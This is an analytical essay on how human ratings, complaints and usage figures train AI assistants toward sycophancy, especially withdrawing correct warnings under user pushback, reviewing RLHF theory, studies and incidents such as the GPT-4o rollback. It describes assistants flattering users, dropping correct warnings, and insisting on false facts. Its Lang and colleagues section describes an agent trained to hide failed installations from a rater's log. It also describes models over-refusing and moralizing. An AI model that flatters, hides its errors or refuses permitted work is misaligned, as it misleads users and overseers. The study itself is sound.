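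The formula gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. A rater who likes answers that confirm correct users and a rater who likes answers that flatter mistaken users would both increase that weight.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated those cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was, in the Anthropic collection and two others. On 299 test items, the model matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

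| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters preferred agreement by 14.5 points in the Anthropic collection, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that human raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

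That conclusion seems right for the three collections together, but Chatbot Arena deserves more weight here than the other two because its voters, real users on an open website, are the most like the landlord. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap also rose with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic collection.

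One possible explanation is that people judge a correction more fairly when it corrects somebody else. But the collections also differ in their requests, models and instructions to raters, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed less open to disagreement. This makes ratings given after pushback harder to learn from, since a user who has just rejected a warning is probably not very open to hearing it again.

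### Disagreement or bluntness

Perhaps people don't mind being corrected and only dislike the way an assistant does it. Naveed and Fain instructed their objective version to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Any of these could have lowered its ratings. If bluntness is the problem, a developer could keep the warnings and word them more kindly.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people rated replies that either took their side or didn't, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. People gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side. Style had no significant effect on those ratings and didn't significantly change how much agreement raised them. Moral trust was the exception, because agreement made less difference to it when the reply was warm.

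Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave three chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One affirmed the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one challenged the user. In one of their studies, 500 people talked briefly to each of the three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot.

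The people who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Yet when Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to one of the chatbots 12 times over three weeks, those with the affirming one rated their conversations as more helpful throughout. Helpfulness ratings therefore probably reflect, in part, whether people felt understood.

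The neutral chatbot didn't argue with anyone, yet people still liked it less than the affirming one. So dislike of being contradicted can't be the whole explanation, and people seem to reward agreement as well. But the chatbots may have differed in tone even though their tone instructions were identical. A second step removed any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may well have made them colder.

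In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. Reactance, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel pushed, averaged 2.75 with the chatbots that kept presenting both sides and 2.09 with those that adopted the person's opinion. Praise did not significantly affect it.

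Praise made agreement seem less sincere. On a seven-point authenticity scale, chatbots that adopted a person's opinion scored 3.55 if they praised the person and 4.09 if they stayed neutral. Chatbots that presented both sides scored 4.03 with praise and 3.71 when neutral.

Sun and Wang's test of tone was weak because participants barely perceived the difference. They rated the praising chatbots at 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones at 4.81. A stronger contrast might have affected reactance too. Listing the pros and cons of self-driving cars, as these chatbots did, is also very different from telling a user that a clause is unlawful.

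Warmth by itself doesn't seem to increase trust much. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people used assistants that differed in warmth and in whether they drew on the user's background. Neither emotional trust nor trust in the assistant's competence differed significantly between the groups.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that bluntness explains most of the lower ratings. People preferred agreement even when the tone instructions were the same, and a warmer style did not make up for disagreement in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But nearly all the conversations were about opinions or personal conflicts, where people may want support more than information. Someone who asks about a drug dose has a stronger reason to want the truth, and may resent a correct warning less. Testing this would take an experiment with correct factual warnings, some warm and some curt.

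Even if kinder wording did make people more receptive to correct warnings, it could do the same for wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people agreed with it more if the chatbot was warm. A landlord outside Massachusetts might therefore accept a friendly but mistaken warning and remove a lawful clause from his lease. Warmth would then lower d_I along with f. The developer would receive fewer complaints about correct warnings, but also fewer about wrong ones, which are the errors users currently report best.

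## How training on ratings teaches a model to give way

Suppose a developer trained an assistant only to draw as few complaints as possible. No developer does exactly this, but the extreme case shows what behavior complaints encourage. When the landlord objects to a warning, the assistant would keep or withdraw it depending on which is less likely to displease him.

A kept warning can draw a complaint whether it is wrong (d_I) or right (f), but a withdrawn one gives grounds for complaint only if it was right (d_C). With p as the chance that the warning is right, keeping it produces fewer complaints only if

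(1 − p)·d_I + p·f < p·d_C

When f is smaller than d_C, this is the same as

p > d_I / (d_I + d_C − f)

Suppose d_I is 0.6 and d_C is 0.05. The table shows how sure the assistant must be before it keeps a warning, depending on what its training minimises.

| What the training minimises | f | Keep the warning if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, counting both kinds equally | any | 50% |
| Complaints | 0 | 92% |
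| Complaints | 0.02 | 95% |
| Complaints | 0.05 or more | never |
| Harm, if wrongful capitulation does four times as much | any | 20% |
| Complaints weighted by that harm | 0 | 75% |

Once f reaches d_C, keeping the warning never produces fewer complaints than dropping it, however sure the assistant is. This may well happen in practice, since people mark an assistant down for disagreeing with them and mostly miss a dropped warning. In the invented month described earlier, users complained about 10% of the correct warnings that the assistant kept and 1% of those it dropped. An assistant trained only on those complaints would learn to withdraw every disputed warning.

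Weighting complaints by harm lowers the bar only to 75%, when it should be 20%. To reach 20%, the developer would have to count each complaint about a wrongful capitulation as 48 complaints about wrongful insistence. That weight is a factor of 4 for the extra harm, multiplied by a factor of 12 to make up for the capitulations that nobody reports. The developer couldn't work out the factor of 12 from complaints, because unreported errors don't appear in them.

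### How training enlarges a small advantage

A real assistant learns from a reward model's scores rather than by doing this sum. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong.

They write x for the prompt, which can include the whole conversation so far, so the landlord's objection is part of it. A possible reply is y. Before this stage of training, the model gives each reply with probability π_base(y | x), and the reward model gives it a score of r(x, y). Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average score without moving too far from the old ones. The ideal solution is

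π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here β is the optimisation strength, or how hard training pushes towards high scores. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its score, then uses Z(x) to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Now take only prompts where the user is wrong, and let A be 1 if a reply agrees with him and 0 if it corrects him. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the chance of agreement by

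Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if, among the replies the model would have given before training, agreeing ones tend to have larger factors than correcting ones. Training then makes the model more sycophantic. If Cov is negative, training makes the model less sycophantic.

When β is small, the direction depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones.

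For example, suppose the model agrees with a mistaken landlord 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by e^β, where β is the optimisation strength. At strength 1 the odds become 1.16, which is a probability of 54%. At strength 2 the model agrees 76% of the time, and at strength 3 it agrees 90% of the time. The same ratings can therefore produce a slightly or an extremely agreeable assistant, depending on the optimisation strength.

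### Where the advantage comes from

When a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, the difference between two scores is usually the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If the reply that agrees with the user scores 1 point higher, raters therefore pick it 73% of the time.

That is a strong preference. Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature moved raters' choices by more than about six percentage points. If raters picked the agreeing reply 56% of the time, its advantage would be only 0.24 points, and training at strength 1 would raise agreement from 30% to 35%. But the result depends on the advantage multiplied by the training strength, β, so even a weak preference can have a large effect when β is high. At strength 4, the same advantage would raise agreement from 30% to 53%.

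Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of reply. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing reply in these mixed pairs. If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, this bias equals the mean reward gap. If it can't, a large enough bias still guarantees that agreeing replies get a higher reward on average.

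Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies sound plausible, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so obviously dangerous that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies still win 54% of the comparisons, but their average log-odds is −0.09. Because this mean gap is slightly negative, very weak training would make the model agree less.

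At strength 1, though, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. Obviously dangerous replies fall from 3% of all replies to less than 0.1%, while plausible ones rise from 27% to 37%. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap can predict the wrong direction of change once training is strong. This is a serious problem for withdrawn warnings, because training will remove the blatant capitulations that raters catch and punish, while the ones they miss become more common.

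Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with a mistaken user. Raters may find agreement more supportive even when they don't share the mistake. Or they may hold the same false belief and prefer the reply that seems correct to them. The researchers call this second reason self-agreement. It should be strongest when people judge replies to their own prompts, so the researchers conjecture that training on these judgments produces more sycophantic reward models than training on other people's judgments.

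They don't test the conjecture, though the Chatbot Arena figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly fit it. If it is right, an assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are about the worst source of ratings on disputed warnings, because the person pressing them has usually just written a message explaining why the warning is wrong.

Ratings can also mistrain a model when the raters are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a collection contains many valid claims, it may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to link agreement with reward more broadly. For example, landlords outside Massachusetts are right to thank the assistant for dropping a mistaken warning, but a model trained on their thanks may then drop the warning in Massachusetts too.

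### What reward models actually prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions where the user disputed or misstated the answer. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer. In others, the model had already answered and the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving evidence.

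For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct him, then compared the average scores of the two sets. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three reward models gave similar results.

Correcting replies therefore scored higher on most prompts, but a reward that favours the wrong reply on a third of disputed questions is still a poor guide. The instructions may also have affected style, making agreeing replies sound more confident or encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that reason.

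Shapira and colleagues then tested whether this tilt predicts how replies change as selection gets stronger. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N acts like a larger β. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt.

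This result is not very surprising, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies. But it does show that a tilt measured on replies written to order carried over to a different model's ordinary replies. In a separate comparison, a version of that model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. One pair of models can't show how often this happens.

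### A penalty for agreeing

If the reward favours agreement, a developer could subtract something from the score of agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest subtraction that stops training from increasing agreement with mistaken users:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. In the worked example, where agreeing replies always score 1 point more, λ is 1, so the penalty cancels the advantage and agreement stays at 30%. This penalty changes the rest of the trained model's behaviour less than any other way of stopping the increase.

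The penalty leaves the model as sycophantic as before, so the 30% remains. It also applies only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues discuss how hard it is to detect agreement reliably, since a reply can endorse a view by selective framing. For disputed warnings, knowing that the user is wrong is probably harder. A developer can know this for trivia questions with recorded answers, but for lease clauses somebody has to check the law. If the developer penalized all agreement, the assistant would also become less willing to withdraw mistaken warnings and would wrongly insist on them more often.

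They haven't tested this exact correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Shapira and colleagues start from raters who prefer agreement. But a rater with no such preference can still reward the wrong behaviour if he can't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer without seeing the web pages that ChatGPT read.

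In their theory, G is the true value of everything that happened. The rater sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and arrives at an expected value, G_obs. The difference between the two is the overestimation error when G_obs is higher than G, and the underestimation error when it is lower. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the model to make G_obs as high as possible.

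Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, comparing the trained model with one that behaves in the truly best way:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the trained model more, on average, and that it looks better to them.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate the trained model less, on average, but that its true value is lower.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that RLHF favours differs from the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. "Deceptive" here doesn't require the model to intend anything.

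In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can skip a component called CUDA, try to install it normally so that any error appears in the log, or try to install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. A suspicious rater marks that log down, but a trusting rater assumes the agent skipped CUDA and rates the log higher than one that shows an error, so RLHF with a trusting rater teaches the agent to hide its errors. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

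Overjustification is the opposite kind of waste. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser explaining last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

A withdrawn warning fits this theory only in part. The landlord can still read the warning, but he can't see the law or what will happen when the tenant leaves. Suppose a lease with his clause is worth 10 to him if the clause is valid and −10 if it isn't. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the assistant's concession has made him 91% sure that it is valid. If the assistant had kept the warning, he would have removed the clause. That lease would be worth 5, but he would value it at 2 because he would think he had given up a valid clause for nothing. In Massachusetts, the numbers would be:

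| | What he thinks the lease is worth | What it is worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps the warning | 2 | 5 | Underestimates by 3 |
| The assistant withdraws it | 8.2 | −10 | Overestimates by 18.2 |

Withdrawing the warning makes the assistant look better and makes the landlord overestimate it more, so this is deceptive inflation. It also strictly meets the definition of overjustification, since the underestimation disappears and the true value falls, although that label is odd for an assistant that has justified nothing.

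The analysis by Lang and colleagues also fits this case less well because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. They mention the possibility that an AI shapes the rater's beliefs by telling him how things turned out, but they leave it out of their analysis. A concession does something like this, since the landlord became surer of his clause only because the assistant agreed with him. The closest match to the hidden error log is an assistant that edits the lease and deletes its own note about the deposit without saying so.

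*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from a problem it calls human misprediction. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the value to the user is settled when the interaction ends. *RLHS* deals with what the user does next and how that turns out for him, which a rater has to predict. The landlord's rating suffers from both problems, because he doesn't know the deposit law and doesn't foresee the tenant's claim next year. Feedback that people give after they know the outcome would address both problems, if the developer could get it.

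Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes correct for what raters can't see. If the developer knows what raters believe when they see a given log, training can take those beliefs into account. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, two different outcomes looked the same to the rater, so even a developer who knew the rater's beliefs perfectly could learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from the ratings.

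That fourth case resembles the lease. The concession and the document look the same whether his clause is valid or void, so the developer can't learn from the landlord's rating how bad a void clause would be. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of work and describes ordinary RLHF as using a faulty model of the rater's beliefs and hoping for the best.

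More ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem either. Averaging enough ratings cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about stress among paid raters, though it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data yet. The statistical point also holds for landlords who all believe that a common clause must be lawful.

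The problem may grow as assistants do more work that users don't see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that checking everything an agent did takes more effort as its tasks get more complex, so evaluators rely on partial evidence. The paper proposes oversight that adapts as the agent finds new ways to mislead.

### When training doesn't push this way

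In Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, training can also push a model away from agreement. If correcting replies scored 1 point more than agreeing ones, the model in the worked example would agree with the mistaken landlord 14% of the time at strength 1 and 5% at strength 2. Raters who reward accuracy would produce that result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight preference in Community Alignment against agreeing with invalid moral claims, which suggests that some raters do reward accuracy.

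Training also adds only a few percentage points of agreement in a model that almost never agrees with a mistaken user. If it agrees 1% of the time before training, a 1-point advantage raises that to about 3% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 2. Shapira and colleagues treat the effect as practically absent for a model that is confident whatever the user says. But 7% is still seven times the original rate, and a model that answers correctly at first may not stay confident when challenged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which invalid and often absurd critiques misled ChatGPT on 22% to over 70% of questions it had first solved correctly.

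The strongest evidence against blaming ratings comes from models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then apply preference training. Two of the three models also went through a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

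One of the tests measures something close to wrongful capitulation. Yang and colleagues asked each model questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed its answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
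| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to give way. Two other tests measured agreement with users' opinions and validation of users' behaviour. Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but most of the sycophancy was present before this training.

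This is hard to reconcile with the belief, common among the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy. It is more consistent with Shapira and colleagues' results. Their theory explains how preference training changes a model's tendency to agree, not where the tendency comes from. If the reward favours correction on most prompts, as it did for their three reward models, a small net change in either direction is roughly what one would expect.

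Yang and colleagues also found signs of the tilt in the training data. For each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training examples produced it. In all three model families, the preferred replies produced it more strongly than the rejected ones. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning.

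All three models are small, and the leading assistants may behave differently. The study also can't rule out an indirect effect of ratings. Much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. If ratings taught those models to give way, the smaller ones may have learned it by imitation. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate collection of human preferences and found less of the sycophantic pattern there than in either kind of training data. This is some evidence against an indirect effect, but it comes from only one collection.

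Rewards that a program checks against facts need not favour agreement. If the reward depends on whether a sum is correct, a model earns nothing by agreeing with a user's wrong sum. According to Shapira and colleagues, a checked reward that did favour such agreement would be a sign that the developer had specified it badly. But this kind of training doesn't necessarily teach a model to keep a correct answer when a user disagrees. OLMo 3 gave way more often after the stage with checked answers, and its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, its largest increase at any stage. Perhaps a model can earn these rewards without ever facing a user who disagrees, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

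A program also can't check many warnings. Developers can instead ask another language model to judge the replies, which removes human raters but not necessarily their bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They had a language model write a grading guide for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

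They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each guide and with an opposite guide that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to play it down. The difference is modest, but it had the same direction for all 20 values. It also grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of growth when a reward has a tilt.

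The differences went in both directions for 20 randomly picked values, so AI judges don't favour agreement in general. A developer could also write a guide that rewards the assistant for keeping a correct warning, but the judge would need to know the deposit law to apply it.

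## How complaints and usage figures shape what companies release

After training, a developer usually has several versions of an assistant and must decide which to release. Complaints and usage figures affect that decision too.

Suppose 1,000 users dispute a warning in one week, and the assistant wrongly insists in 30 of these disputes and wrongly gives way in 100. If users report 60% of the first kind of error and 5% of the second, the company receives 18 complaints about insistence and 5 about giving way. Wrongful insistence then appears 3.6 times as common as wrongly giving way, though it is actually less common. The complaints inflate the ratio of the first error to the second by d_I / d_C, the ratio of their reporting rates. This factor is 12 here, and it doesn't depend on how many errors of each type there are.

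Suppose the company tests a new version that gives in more easily. It drops 15 of the 30 wrong warnings, but it also drops 60 correct ones that the old version kept. Complaints fall from 23 to 17, while errors rise from 130 to 175. A manager who saw only the complaints would release the new version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

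Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have settled the question. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

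The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

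*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also describes the role of usage figures, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

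OpenAI's spokesperson defended counting return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often fair, but a landlord whose lease is unlawful has as much reason to come back as one whose lease is lawful.

After only a few days, OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a less blatantly sycophantic version from late March that had been the default before. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

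The case is weaker as evidence about training. OpenAI describes several changes that may have combined, and calls this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes address the decision that went wrong. OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but this would help only if users eventually learned of the errors. For example, the landlord will still be satisfied in five years if the tenant never asks for her interest.

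### Flattery that users could see

The GPT-4o case is also the main objection to the claim that wrongful capitulation goes unnoticed. Within days, users complained loudly that the model agreed too much, and the company withdrew the product. If d_C is so small, this reaction needs explaining.

Most of the published complaints were about obvious flattery. In *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, Tangermann quotes a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT called an ordinary remark "deep as hell". Another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said it had potential. Both users could judge the remark and the café idea for themselves.

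Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a more serious complaint, in which a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. This is much closer to the case of the man with kidney disease, though nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT first gave a warning and then withdrew it.

So the episode gives little evidence of how often users notice when an AI withdraws a correction, and the good A/B results suggest that many users didn't mind even the praise.

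Removing the flattery could even make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose one wrongful capitulation in ten comes with gushing praise, and users report 40% of those but only 1% of the others. Then d_C is about 5%, and it falls to 1% if the developer removes the praise and changes nothing else. Every 100 wrongful capitulations then produce one complaint instead of five, so the problem looks mostly solved.

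OpenAI cut flattery again on 29 October 2026, in an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, that also made its answers shorter. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, this should mean fewer openings such as "Great question!" But Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the last one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. These tests don't measure whether the model gives way when users push back, and the shorter answers may have caused some of the decline. Still, accuracy can evidently get worse while a developer works on the tone that users complain about.

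### Arguments that anyone could check

Some of the best-known chatbot failures involve a chatbot insisting on something false. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes one from February 2023, when a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the latest *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film would come out in December 2022, which it said was "in the future", even though the same message gave the current date as 12 February 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone was faulty and told the user to apologise.

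Microsoft told Pringle that user feedback was "critical" for finding such problems, and it soon limited how people could use the chatbot (The Decoder, *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*). But Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found that a user in India had complained about an argumentative Bing chatbot on a Microsoft forum in November 2022. That complaint wasn't enough to get the behaviour fixed, which probably took many people seeing it at once.

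In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3, which denied that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* says that he showed it news articles, images and search results, and it accused him of faking them. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and once he did, Gemini found the date and apologised. A user of Google's developer forum had already reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that an earlier model questioned the date, but backed down when asked about it.

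In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told WIRED that this had not happened, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). WIRED asked only one question, so there was no pushback. But In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) is a complaint that reproduces an entire argument with ChatGPT about Maduro.

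In September, a video spread of ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that an OpenAI employee told the video's maker that the voice mode ran on an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so. The maker asked why pushback didn't trigger this, and the employee called it a "good point". Checking the evidence again after pushback could also reduce wrongful capitulation, because it could lead an assistant to keep a right answer as well as drop a wrong one.

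Anyone could settle these disputes by checking a calendar, reading a newspaper or counting letters, so a screenshot or short video was enough to expose the error. A screenshot of the landlord's conversation would show an assistant politely agreeing with him, and readers would need to know Massachusetts law to see the problem. The public cases therefore fit a high d_I, at least for simple facts. They can't show how common wrongful insistence is, because funny, easily checked errors spread much further than others.

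### Cold, preachy and contrary models

Companies also hear from users who find their models too cold or too ready to lecture. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

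OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The goal didn't require making ChatGPT more agreeable, but if GPT-5's firmness was one reason people used it less, the goal gave OpenAI a reason to make it less firm, whether or not the firmness was right.

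People who give a disagreeing assistant lower ratings may also use it less. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study of 482 adults who considered personal dilemmas with no right answer. People whose reasoning the chatbot challenged were less interested in using AI for similar conversations but didn't become significantly less confident in their choice. A company would see the lost interest in its usage figures. But the study measured only intentions and, like most of the rating experiments, didn't test factual warnings.

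Users next complained about preachiness. Entrepreneur reports that users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT kept telling them to take a breath, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model with fewer refusals, caveats and "moralizing preambles", and said these changes directly reflected user feedback. The complaints were probably fair in many cases. For example, when asked to help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, the previous model opened with a long explanation of what it couldn't do.

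Users may call a caveat preachy because it is pointless or because it is right but unwelcome. OpenAI checked accuracy separately on two sets of conversations. One set came from chats that users had flagged for factual errors, so it included only errors that somebody had noticed. The other covered fields such as medicine, law and finance. With web access, the new model's rate of invented or false claims fell by 22.5% on the flagged set and by 26.8% on the other. So there is no sign that OpenAI reduced only the errors that users report, but neither figure shows whether the new model left out caveats that people needed.

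Companies don't always make their models more likely to agree with users. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models qualify or dispute claims that are simply correct. He wonders whether this comes from training against sycophancy. If it does, developers have been training models towards behaviour that users can see and complain about. Horn finds this behaviour less bad than GPT-4o's flattery but still irritating.

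### Effort goes to what a company can measure

Two economic models help explain why a company might keep making this mistake even if its staff want accurate assistants. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. For example, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

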